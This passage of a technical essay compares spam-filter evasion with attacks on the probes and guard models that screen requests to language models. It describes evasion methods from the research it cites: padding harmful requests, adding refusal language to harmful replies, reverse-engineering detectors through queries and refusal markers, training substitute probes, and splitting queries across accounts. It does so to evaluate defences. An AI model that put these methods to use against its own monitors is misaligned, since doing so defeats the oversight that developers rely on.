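The averaging probe missed nearly every request, even though it read activations. The selected probe read the same kind of activations and missed 3%, so the activations contained the information needed to detect the requests, and the averaging probe lost it when it combined the scores. Both sides of the argument are partly right. Padding defeats a badly designed probe just as it defeated spam filters, but an engineer can use the activations to design one that withstands this padding.

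Text classifiers can also catch harmful requests buried in harmless text. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of them, while the smaller Flash-Lite missed more than half. The selected probe missed somewhat fewer than Flash on this test, but its main advantage was its much lower cost.

Instead of changing a probe's design, developers can train it on padded examples. Training on long inputs cut the attention probe's miss rate from 88% to 1.3%, but cost 22 times as much because the activations for a million tokens take up so much memory. Spam researchers had used the same remedy. Jorgensen and colleagues describe earlier work by Webb and others, who tested four filters on spam that contained portions of legitimate messages. The filters' accuracy fell from as much as 98% to between 50% and 75%, but improved after they were trained on such messages. Because emails were short, this cost much less than training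 a probe on whole collections of code.

### Why a maximum raises false alarms

A detector that acts on its highest score has more chances to make a mistake when a text is longer. Suppose that each window of harmless text has a probability $p$ of crossing the threshold by accident, and that the windows are independent. For $n$ windows, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a million, a text with 1,000 windows causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a text with 900,000 windows causes one 59% of the time. To keep the rate at 1% for the longer text, the engineer would have to raise the threshold until $p$ was about one in 90 million, and the probe would then miss more harmful requests. In practice, neighbouring windows overlap and long documents contain repetition, so false alarms increase more slowly than the formula implies.

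Jorgensen and colleagues hardly faced this problem because they divided each email into only two or three parts. Chen and colleagues' method can produce dozens. A 32,000-word input makes about 64 parts of 512 words, and if a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless parts, independently of one another, it would flag 47% of harmless inputs of that length. Splitting the input, as the spam researchers did, therefore works on long inputs only if the detector very rarely flags a harmless part.

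Averaging over a short window reduces the effect of a single stray token. If one token scores +5 and the nine around it score −1, the window averages −0.4 and the probe doesn't flag the text, whereas a probe that uses the highest single score would. MultiMax uses the highest-scoring token for each of its heads, and those tokens can be in different parts of the text. That probably explains why the 20-head version flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs, although Kramár and colleagues didn't isolate the cause.

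In an automated search at Google DeepMind, a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code and also arrived at designs similar to MultiMax. The final design missed 4.8% of the buried requests and flagged 1.7% of the harmless long inputs, so a probe can take maximums without raising many false alarms.

Short windows work best when the harmful tokens are close together. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that became clearly malicious only over several turns of a conversation, compared with 9% of plain, short attacks. The averaging probe missed 63% of the multi-turn attacks, so windows were still an improvement. But they can't be expected to detect a harmful plan that no single passage reveals.

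For short texts, a maximum may not be the best choice either. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compares ways of reading activations on texts of up to 512 tokens. A probe that read only the last token ranked a violation above an acceptable text 95% of the time, compared with 88% for a maximum over all tokens and 85% for an average. The last token's activations can contain information from everything before it, so the language model has already combined the evidence.

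That advantage might disappear with heavy padding. A language model draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Chen and colleagues examined guard models and found that the share of the last token's attention going to the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five from the shortest inputs to the longest. They studied the models' verdicts, not probes, but a probe that reads only the last token could miss the harmful passage for the same reason.

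### When refusal language looks like a sign of safety

A few harmless words can mislead a detector that has learned to treat them as strong evidence of safety. Lowd and Meek's maximum-entropy filter had learned to treat its best good words this way. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that several guard models had learned to do the same with the language of refusal.

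The cause appears to be how researchers build the training data. They often get safe replies to harmful requests from a language model that refuses, and harmful replies from one without safety training. Refusal language then appears almost entirely in the safe examples. In one widely used collection, WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests carried the label "unharmful". In another, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals carried the label "harmful". A guard trained on such data has almost no examples of harmful replies that contain a refusal.

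Feng and colleagues tested whether adding refusal language to harmful replies changed a guard's verdict to harmless. They tried three phrasings on each reply and counted a failure if the guard had originally judged the reply harmful and any phrasing changed that verdict. Across nine guards, the failure rate in their main comparison ranged from 5% to 38%. The guard with the highest rate was trained on WildGuardMix. Adding neutral sentences changed its verdict on fewer than 1% of the replies, so adding text alone doesn't explain its failures. Smaller guards generally failed more often than larger ones from the same family.

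The two guards with the lowest failure rates were trained on a dataset with more varied safe replies, including some that explained the potential harm or offered other help. Their failure rates were close to those for neutral sentences. This fits the explanation that unbalanced training data caused the problem, although training data was not the only difference between these guards and the others.

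Five of the guards also classify whether a reply is a refusal. When refusal language changed their verdict from harmful to harmless, it also changed their refusal classification in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard. Many of the errors therefore came from a direct association between refusal language and safety, rather than from misclassifying harmful replies as refusals.

Feng and colleagues repaired seven guards by switching off the internal components that contributed most to the mistake, without retraining the rest of the model. They switched off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they considered. The average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The average F1 for detecting harmful replies fell by only 0.3 points on the same test, and the guards still recognised nearly all genuine refusals.

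When spammers overused a good word, engineers could correct the filter by retraining it on recent mail. Feng and colleagues showed that engineers can also remove a bad association from a trained guard once they know about it. Judging each part of a reply separately might also help, because the guard would assess the harmful part without the refusal next to it. The researchers didn't test this.

They didn't test probes either. A probe that reads the model's reply could learn the same shortcut if its training examples had the same imbalance, since reading activations doesn't correct the labels. Engineers could check for this before release by testing the probe on harmful replies that contain refusal language.

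## What an attacker can learn from being refused

Spammers who had to guess which words to add needed at least 112 to get half of the blocked spam past one of Lowd and Meek's two filters. When they could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked, nine words were enough against one filter and 29 against the other. They learned a little about the filter's weights from each verdict. Users of an AI service may learn about its detector from refusals in a similar way. The theory of such attacks dates from 2005, and some of its assumptions fit an internal-state detector badly.

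### The cheapest message that gets through

Lowd and Meek defined adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE) as the task of finding one good disguise for a message, without necessarily reconstructing the whole filter. The filter's verdict is $c(x)=1$ if it blocks message $x$ and $c(x)=0$ if it delivers it. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one delivered message, can't see the filter's weights, and can query the filter with any other message to see its verdict.

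The attacker also has a cost function, which measures how much worse a message is than the one the attacker would ideally send. If $x^*$ is the ideal message and changing feature $i$ costs $a_i$ per unit, then

$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x^*_i|$$

Removing the product's name would hurt a spammer more than most other changes. The simplest measure of this harm counts every change as 1, so the total is the number of words the spammer adds, removes or obscures.

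The minimal adversarial cost is the cost of the cheapest message that the filter delivers:

$$\text{MAC}(c,a)=\min_{x\,:\,c(x)=0}a(x)$$

The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model could see every weight and so compute this minimum directly. In ACRE, the attacker has to approach it through queries. Lowd and Meek call a family of filters ACRE $k$-learnable if some method always finds a delivered message that costs at most $k$ times the minimum, within a limited number of queries. That number can grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages. This limit rules out trying every combination of words, since 1,000 words have $2^{1000}$ combinations.

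Some filters resist any such method, though the hypothetical one that Lowd and Meek describe would be useless for email. It delivers only two messages and blocks everything else. An attacker who knows the message that serves them less well can find the other only by luck or by trying an impractically large number of messages.

### What one changed word reveals

Spam filters that add up word weights are much easier to explore. The made-up filter from earlier, for example, blocks any message that scores above 2.20. The attacker starts with a legitimate message, "Meeting agenda tonight", and changes it one word at a time into a spam message, "Free prize tonight".

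| Message | Score (hidden from the attacker) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting agenda tonight | −4.38 | Delivered |
| Agenda tonight | −2.08 | Delivered |
| Tonight | −1.39 | Delivered |
| Free tonight | 0.22 | Delivered |
| Free prize tonight | 3.22 | Blocked |

The last two messages differ only in the word "prize", so "prize" must have a positive weight. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness. The blocked message in the pair is not far above the threshold, so the attacker can use it to test other words. Adding "meeting" gets it delivered, so "meeting" has a negative weight. Adding "agenda" or "regards" leaves it blocked, because each lowers the score by less than the 1.02 needed. The test misses these two useful words, which a blocked message closer to the threshold would have revealed.

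An attacker who can set features to any number, rather than only switch them on or off, can measure the relative sizes of the weights as well as their signs. The attacker changes one feature gradually until the verdict flips, and the size of the change shows how large that feature's weight is compared with the others. The lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the most weight relative to its cost. The made-up probe in the first section had weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5 and gave a score of 0.9. If it fires above zero and a unit change costs the same for every feature, lowering the third activation by 0.6 is enough, while the second would have to fall by 1.8. Lowd and Meek proved that linear filters over continuous features are ACRE $(1+\varepsilon)$-learnable for any small $\varepsilon$ when costs follow the formula above, which means the attacker can get as close to the minimum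 cost as desired by making more queries.

Words are harder to test because a message either contains a word or doesn't. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, and most researchers believe such problems have no fast general solution. Suppose the threshold and every weight are whole numbers, except for one word's weight of 0.5. That word changes the verdict only when the weights of the other words in the message add up to exactly the threshold. To find out whether any combination does, the attacker has to solve the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

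When every change counts equally, linear filters over yes/no features are ACRE 2-learnable, which means an attacker can always find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The method starts from any delivered message. It undoes every unnecessary change, replaces two changes with one wherever the filter still delivers the result, and stops when neither step works. If some disguise needed fewer than half as many changes, at least one of its changes would lower the score by more than the two weakest current changes together, so the method could still make a replacement. In the made-up filter, it would replace "agenda" and "regards" with "meeting".

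*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) later extended the theory to any classifier whose blocked or delivered region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The attacker it describes can also evade the filter with close to the smallest possible change to the message, without reconstructing the boundary.

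Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if an engineer can efficiently train a classifier from examples, an attacker who sees enough of its verdicts can efficiently train a close copy. The verdicts are themselves labelled examples, so the same learning method works on them. However, the copy is accurate on average over ordinary inputs, so it may be less accurate on an attacker's disguised messages.

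### How many queries it took

Lowd and Meek tried the method for yes/no features on naive Bayes and maximum-entropy filters they had trained on Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer could change only English words, from either a dictionary of 23,000 or a list of 1,000. Lowd and Meek ran 1,000 trials for each combination of filter and word list.

| Filter | Words the spammer could use | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries in one trial |
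|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 at random | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 at random | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

More than half of the time, the disguise took at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and it never took more than 50% extra, although the theorem's upper bound is 100%. These figures exclude the trials in which the spammer never found a first sign witness, which were 16% of those against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually find one by starting from a different pair of messages.

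The shorter word lists cut the number of queries by about 90%. Against the maximum entropy filter, disguising a message with these lists typically took only two more words, so a spammer with some idea of which words to try loses little by ignoring the rest.

In their companion study of good-word attacks, Lowd and Meek looked for a list of words that would work on many messages. The spammer could stop after finding enough good words, or keep testing to find the best ones. This table gives the number of words needed to get half the blocked spam through, with the number of queries in brackets.

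| How the spammer chose words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Testing until enough words worked | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Testing for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum-entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to exploit once the spammer could test it, because it relied more heavily on a few words. Lowd and Meek retrained it to keep its weights smaller. The spammer then needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. Even smaller weights might have made it harder to beat but less accurate on ordinary mail.

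A spammer can use what they learn from querying a filter across a whole campaign. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. The pharmacy campaign that Kanich and colleagues measured sent about 350 million messages, so 69,000 queries would have added 0.02% to its volume. Somebody who wants one harmful answer from a language model would be making all their queries for that single answer, unless the same disguise works for other requests or other people.

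### What carries over to a probe

Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can get past a filter that adds up weighted, continuous inputs with almost the smallest change possible, assuming the attacker can set those inputs directly. A linear probe seems to be this kind of filter, because it computes a weighted sum of activations, which can take any value. But a user of an AI service controls only the words, and changing one word can alter thousands of activations at once.

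The theorem about yes/no features doesn't apply either, since a word has no fixed weight in a probe. In the made-up spam filter, a sign witness for "prize" shows that the word counts against every message that contains it. If changing one word in a request gets it past a probe, the attacker learns that the change works in that request but may learn little about any other. Vorobeychik and Li's result about copying applies less strongly for a similar reason. An engineer can easily train a probe on activations, but an attacker who sees only text and verdicts would also have to learn how the language model turns text into activations.

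An attacker can still test a probe and search for a disguise that gets past it, even without a theorem that guarantees success. In November 2025, researchers who tested probes as black boxes reported finding failures.

There is also some evidence that such searches are harder against a language-model service than against a spam filter. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme made about 198,000 attempts on its production system and found one high-risk vulnerability. The median number of queries was lower than that in all but one row of Lowd and Meek's first table. The comparison is rough, because the participants tried many unrelated ideas and had to get detailed answers to several questions, whereas the simulated spammer followed one systematic method and only needed to get one message delivered.

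When a spam filter blocks a test message, the spammer knows that the filter did it. But when an AI service refuses a request, the language model may have refused by itself, which shows nothing about the detector. This could make testing much less informative, but some services remove the ambiguity. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a documentation page for developers, explains that a classifier's refusal arrives with its own marker and names a policy area such as cybersecurity, while a refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text.

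Developers have good reason to want this marker, because their software may need to clear the conversation or send the request to another model, and it can't respond correctly if every refusal looks the same. But the marker also gives an attacker more information than a spammer gets from learning whether a message was blocked or delivered.

A refusal doesn't identify which stage of a cascade made the decision. If a probe flags a request and the second classifier clears it, the user sees a normal answer and never learns about the flag. This may not matter to an attacker who only wants to get past the whole system, since ACRE treats everything between the query and the verdict as one classifier, but an attacker trying to learn how the probe works gets less information.

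Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce two different replies, and a detector that reads replies may stop only one of them. Lowd and Meek left open the question of when ACRE works against a classifier that gives inconsistent results.

### Queries that leave a record

A spammer could test a filter from a mailbox that looked like anyone else's, but an AI company can log every request, see which ones its detector flagged and connect them to an account. In the attacks that Lowd and Meek describe, the test messages score close to the filter's threshold and many differ by a single word. A company could look for that pattern across requests even if no single request looked serious.

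Suppose a model refuses half of an attacker's queries and the company closes each account after ten refusals. The active attack on naive Bayes that needed the fewest queries, 3,083, would produce about 1,540 refusals and use up about 154 accounts. A search with 9,000 queries would use up 450 accounts, which is a serious obstacle if accounts are hard to replace.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that an automated attack on deployed text classifiers took about 660,000 queries and raised enough flags to get accounts banned under realistic conditions. It suggests monitoring requests in batches as one defence.

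The company can't set the limit on refusals too low, because legitimate users are refused too. In Anthropic's month-long trial, the probe and the second classifier marked 0.05% of traffic for refusal. At that rate, a user who sent 1,000 ordinary requests would average half a refusal, and ten would be very unusual. A biologist or security researcher whose work resembles misuse would reach ten much sooner. Attackers can also divide their queries among many accounts to stay under the limit, so the company has to recognise similar requests from different users.

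Limiting queries doesn't stop an attacker from guessing. In the spam experiments, a spammer without queries was limited to the attacks in the first row of the table, which still worked but needed about four times as many added words against naive Bayes and 17 times as many against maximum entropy. If a long or clumsy disguise also makes a language model's answer worse, losing access to queries could be a bigger setback for an AI user than it was for a spammer.

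### Detectors that attackers can copy

Logs and account limits don't help against an attacker who can test a copy of the detector in private. The precedent is the phishing filter that Google built into its Chrome browser to score each page a user visited. Liang, Su and colleagues reverse-engineered it in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016).

The filter was a logistic regression, like a linear probe. It had 2,130 weighted scoring rules, built from 1,009 features of a page's address, structure and text. Google tried to hide the features by storing only a hash of each one, a scrambled form that nobody can directly reverse. But the researchers hashed likely words and addresses themselves and looked for matches. They recovered 81% of the features this way or directly from the program, which gave them 84.8% of the rules in full.

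They then tested 100 recent phishing pages and got all of them past the filter, either by adding features the filter counted as innocent or by removing ones it counted as suspicious. When they added features of the page's structure, they needed only 2.2 per page on average. Adding innocent features is the same method as the good-word attack, and they did it without querying Google.

A page that fooled the filter on the user's computer also avoided a check by Google's servers, because Chrome requested that check only for pages the filter scored as suspicious. Google's developers had argued that phishers couldn't disguise a page from a related classifier on the servers without making the page less useful or less like the site it imitated. But Liang and colleagues could add features that visitors wouldn't notice. They concluded that closing the source code or making it deliberately confusing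 would only slow an attacker down, and they left the protection of such classifiers as an open problem.

An AI company that keeps its probe on its own servers avoids this exposure, but if the underlying language model is public, an attacker can train a substitute probe on it. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. An ordinary automated attack got 75% of its harmful replies past the probe, and an attack guided by a separately trained probe got 93% past. The two probes had learned nearly the same thing, so keeping one secret gave little protection.

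The model's weights are therefore as sensitive as the probe's. Outsiders can't access either set of weights for a closed model such as Claude or Gemini. This matters less for an open model, because anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the detector.

### Noisy answers and random choices

Consistent verdicts help the attacker, but Lowd and Meek doubted that making them inconsistent would help the defender much. Random errors would defeat their algorithms as written, but an attacker could repeat each query and go by the majority. If each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of five verdicts is wrong less than 1% of the time. The attack then needs five times as many queries, which was a small burden for a spammer but may be a larger one for somebody who risks losing an account with each refusal.

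Random errors also hurt the defender. A detector that randomly reverses 10% of its verdicts refuses about one in ten harmless requests and lets through about one in ten plainly harmful ones, so a person could get an answer in about ten tries without disguising the request.

Adding noise only near the threshold would disrupt less ordinary traffic. But as Lowd and Meek point out, an attacker could then identify the messages near the threshold by their inconsistent verdicts.

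A better kind of randomness is to train two good detectors and choose between them at random for each request. Vorobeychik and Li worked out when this helps. Let $\Delta$ be the share of inputs on which the two detectors disagree and $p$ the probability of using the first. An attacker who copies the detector that the defender uses more often will be wrong about the defender's verdicts at a rate of

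$$\Delta\,\min(p,\,1-p)$$

This is highest when $p$ is one half. Now suppose that the attacker finds a message that gets past one of the detectors. Half of the time the defender uses that detector and the attack succeeds. The other half of the time, the attack succeeds only if the second detector agrees with the first. Altogether the chance of success is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-\Delta)=1-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}$$

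If the detectors disagree on 10% of inputs, the attack still succeeds 95% of the time. Two accurate detectors can't disagree much, because whenever they do, one of them is wrong. If each has an error rate of 5%, their disagreement rate $\Delta$ is at most 10%. In the model, more accurate detectors therefore do worse after a targeted attack, though Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend bad detectors. They found the same effect in an experiment with emails from the company Enron. Choosing at random between two spam filters made them harder to copy, but the benefit faded as the filters learned from more data and became more alike.

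They advise a defender facing a targeted attack to use each detector half the time, even if one is more accurate. Against attackers who don't aim at particular inputs, the defender should usually use the more accurate one. They place ordinary spam closer to the second case and carefully aimed phishing closer to the first. A person who wants one particular harmful answer is more like a phisher, so on this analysis an AI company has more reason to randomise than an email provider did.

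However, the model measures disagreement on ordinary inputs. Two detectors that agree on nearly all of those may disagree much more on disguised requests, as Anthropic's probe and text classifier seemed to when Cunningham and colleagues compared how they ranked jailbreaks. Choosing between detectors at random would then protect better than the 95% figure suggests. Anthropic runs both detectors on every suspicious request, which uses their disagreement every time but gives the attacker a fixed target again.

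### Secret keys

Cryptographers long ago stopped relying on secret methods. They assume the attacker knows how a system works and keep only a short key secret. Builders of network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in computer traffic, tried to do the same by making the detector's calculations depend on a secret key.

Two of these systems failed when attackers could interact with them. *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues, 2015) reports that an attacker could recover the key with a small number of queries. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) reports the same kind of failure in Anagram, which used a secret mask to decide how to process each packet of data. An attacker who recovered the mask could evade that detector more easily than a version with no randomness.

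An ordinary probe detects a pattern that the language model already has, so a second probe detects it too. In March 2026, Aremu and colleagues proposed activation watermarking, which uses a key to pick a random direction $w$, a list of numbers as long as the list of the model's activations. They then train the model so that its activations point towards $w$ while it writes a harmful reply and away from $w$ while it writes a harmless one. The training also keeps the model's choice of words close to what it was before.

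To check a reply, the detector computes the cosine similarity between $w$ and the activations $h_t$ at each token:

$$c_t=\frac{h_t\cdot w}{\lVert h_t\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The detector averages these values over the reply, giving later tokens more weight because harmful content tends to become more explicit, and fires if the average exceeds a threshold. An attacker who knows the method can build a similar detector with a different key. But random directions with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular. With 3,000 entries, their cosine similarity is typically about 0.02, so practice against one key should help little against another.

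Aremu and colleagues compared their detector with an ordinary probe and two text classifiers, all set to flag 1% of harmless replies. The table shows the share of harmful replies each one missed under an automated attack, first with the attack in its ordinary form and then with a substitute detector guiding it.

| Detector | Missed, ordinary attack | Missed, attack guided by a substitute |
|---|---|---|
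| Llama Guard 3 (text classifier) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (text classifier) | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

The headline result of 37% supports the idea that a secret key makes a substitute less useful. But an attacker free to choose would apparently do better without a substitute, since the ordinary attack, which ignored the detector, got 68% of its harmful replies past the watermark. This comparison is approximate because the two columns come from different sets of replies. If each detector faces the attack that works better against it, the watermark misses 68% of harmful replies and the others miss between 88% and 93%, which is still an improvement, but a smaller one than the 37% suggests.

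Practising against several keys didn't help the attacker much either. Of 1,000 candidate prompts, only 16 got past four substitute detectors at once, and six of those also got past a fifth detector whose key the attack had never used. The sample is small, but that rate is about the same as after practice against one key. The defence also makes the model worse at some tasks for honest users, because it changes the model itself. Scores fell by 2.2 percentage points on a coding test and 1.7 on school mathematics problems, and hardly changed on some other tests.

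All of these results depend on the attacker never seeing the detector's verdicts. Aremu and colleagues designed the method for silent monitoring, in which a company records a flag without the user noticing, and they make no claim about attackers who can query the detector. Visible refusals would let an attacker use every request to test the detector, which is how the keys of the two intrusion detectors were recovered. A company that wants to protect the key may therefore have to let the reply finish and act on the account later, which is too late if the attacker needed only one answer.

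## Whether internal state reveals more than the words do

A probe is harder to explore than a spam filter partly because no single word has a fixed effect on its score. That helps the company only if the probe responds to what a request means. If it mostly detects words and phrases common in harmful requests, it is effectively a word-counting filter, and the history of spam filtering applies to it almost unchanged.

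Strictly speaking, activations can't contain more information than the text, because the language model computes them from the text. But the model has already done much of the work of interpretation, and a small classifier can't do that work from word counts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* puts the useful version of the question as an inequality:

$$I(a(x);Y\mid S(x))>0$$

Here $a(x)$ denotes the activations for text $x$, $Y$ is the correct label, and $S(x)$ is the surface of the text (its words, tone and length). The quantity $I$ measures how much the activations help predict the label once the surface is known. If $I$ is zero, a good surface-based filter would be as accurate as a probe.

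### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Researchers found a signal for refusal first. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations stopped the model from refusing. Many researchers then assumed that the direction also represented harm.

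Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one signal at the last token of the user's request and another at the last of the fixed tokens that the software adds after the request to open the model's reply. The most informative cases were the model's mistakes, such as harmful requests that it answered. For these, the activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but the activations just before the reply resembled those for other requests that the model answered.

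The researchers also changed the activations directly. They gave the model a harmless request, then asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". When the researchers posted *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. They replied that the refusal direction may just make the model produce typical refusal words. The experiment therefore separates a judgment of harm from the production of those words, which is narrower than a decision to refuse. *HARC* (2026) also reports that the two directions diverge in some layers, and it finds the same structure in five model families.

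Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, on the harm signal. It reads the last token of the request and compares the activations there with the averages for a set of harmful and a set of harmless examples:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h_\ell,\mu_\ell^{+})-\cos(h_\ell,\mu_\ell^{-})\right]$$

At layer $\ell$ of $L$, $h_\ell$ is the request's activations, and $\mu_\ell^{+}$ and $\mu_\ell^{-}$ are the average activations for harmful and harmless examples. The score is the request's average similarity to the harmful examples minus its average similarity to the harmless ones, and the detector fires if the score is zero or higher. If those similarities are 0.62 and 0.55, the score is 0.07 and the detector fires.

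On persuasively worded harmful requests to a Qwen2 model, Latent Guard, which reads the model's activations, was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Meta's text classifier, Llama Guard 3. The gap suggests that activations reveal more than the words do, but a detector can also catch more harmful requests because its threshold for flagging them is lower.

### Judgment and plan

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, examined what such detectors measure. They split a detector's score for a request into two parts:

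$$s(x)=a\,J(x)+b\,P(x)+\varepsilon$$

$J$ is the model's judgment of the request, based on features such as its topic and the act it asks for. $P$ is the model's plan, meaning how likely it is to refuse. The weights $a$ and $b$ set how much each counts, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. In this made-up example, both detectors fire when the score is above 0.5. One weights the judgment at 0.9 and the plan at 0.1, and the other does the reverse.

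| Request | Judgment | Plan | Score led by judgment | Score led by plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plainly worded | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The same request, persuasively worded | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Harmless, with an alarming word | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

A detector that tracks whether the model plans to refuse will share the model's mistakes. If persuasive wording gets the model to answer a request it should have refused, that wording also lowers the detector's score, so the detector misses the request. If the model is about to refuse a harmless request, the detector flags it too. Such a detector can predict refusals with little compute, and it may catch cases where the model nearly refused, but it isn't an independent check on the model.

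On ordinary requests the two kinds of detector look alike, because models usually refuse what is harmful. Mishra and colleagues therefore looked at requests on which models disagree. Take all the requests that exactly one of two models, A and B, refused. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be how often A's detector gives a request that A refused a higher score than one that A answered, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B. Then

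$$\Pi_{AB}=\pi_{AB}+\pi_{BA}-1$$

If both detectors measured only how harmful the wording looks, they would give the same scores. B answered every request that A refused, so scores that rank A's refusals above B's 70% of the time would rank B's above A's 30% of the time, and $\Pi$ would be zero. $\Pi$ is positive when each detector follows its own model's decisions.

For Latent Guard, the median $\Pi$ was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. The model's own probability of opening with a refusal scored 0.45 on the same measure. These results support Zhao and colleagues' claim that the two positions carry different signals, and extend it to 15 open models from four developers. However, the test would miss a plan that all the models shared.

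### Word counts as the competitor

A harm signal that is separate from refusal may still be no better than a word filter. Mishra and colleagues compared classifiers that use only the text with 38 activation-based detectors, which differed in method, training examples and reading position. The simplest text classifier gives weights to words and pairs of words, much like a maximum-entropy spam filter. Two others use sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small separate model produces to summarise a text.

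All the detectors, including the word-frequency classifier, were nearly perfect on new requests from the same sources as the training data. The harder test used 2,248 misleadingly reworded requests. Some were harmful requests in slang or persuasive language, some were harmless requests with an alarming word or two, and some had the same jailbreak-style text around either a harmful or a harmless request.

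The table gives medians over the 15 models. The researchers trained every detector except Llama Guard 3 on the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples, and the activation-based ones use activations from the end of the request. For the last column, the researchers set each detector to flag as many harmless requests as the model itself refused, typically 4.5%.

| Detector | Input | Ranked a harmful request above a harmless one | Harmful requests caught |
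|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Activations | 65% | 24% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 81% | 32% |
| Small neural-network probe | Activations | 81% | 36% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Text | 75% | 24% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | Text | 79% | 33% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | Text | 81% | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 81% | 40% |
| The model's own refusals | | | 32% |

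The word-frequency classifier ranked harm better than the published version of Latent Guard in every model. That version used only 200 training examples, but training on 20 times as many raised its median ranking score by just three points, from 62% to 65%.

Llama Guard 3 also ranked requests, even persuasively worded ones, better than the published Latent Guard did in every model. But its threshold led it to flag only 11% of the persuasively worded requests whose plain versions it had flagged. The large gap Zhao and colleagues reported between the two detectors on such requests may therefore have come mostly from where each detector's threshold was set.

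The linear probe beat the word-frequency classifier, so the activations offered more than word counts. But the probe only matched sentence embeddings from a small model unrelated to the protected one. Activations had one clear advantage, on persuasive requests, where the linear probe's ranking score was 11 percentage points higher than that of the linear classifier on embeddings, and higher in all 15 models. That advantage required 2,000 examples of each kind.

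Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, compared probes with naive Bayes, the method of the early spam filters. On requests like those in the training data, naive Bayes was usually more than 95% accurate and the probes more than 98%. The small difference shows only that the test was easy. In a more informative experiment, they replaced the harmful content of requests with something harmless but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When the researchers also rephrased those versions, the probes classified most of them as harmless.

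The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful examples. Each had trained on one harmful and one harmless collection, so phrasing reliably distinguished the two, just as refusal language did for the guard models. A larger language model didn't help. Probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught at most 17% of the requests in two harmful collections they hadn't trained on.

### Tests in which the words mislead

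A probe that learned a shortcut from poor training data may have left useful information in the activations unused. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and in similar form. For example, a request to deploy malware and a request to analyse it for a legitimate investigation use much the same vocabulary. Probes on five models ranked harmful requests above harmless ones more than 99% of the time on ordinary collections of requests, but only 70% to 86% of the time on 70 matched pairs. Word-based classifiers also got worse. When trained on matched pairs instead, probes could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the activations of all three models where Schwarz tried this.

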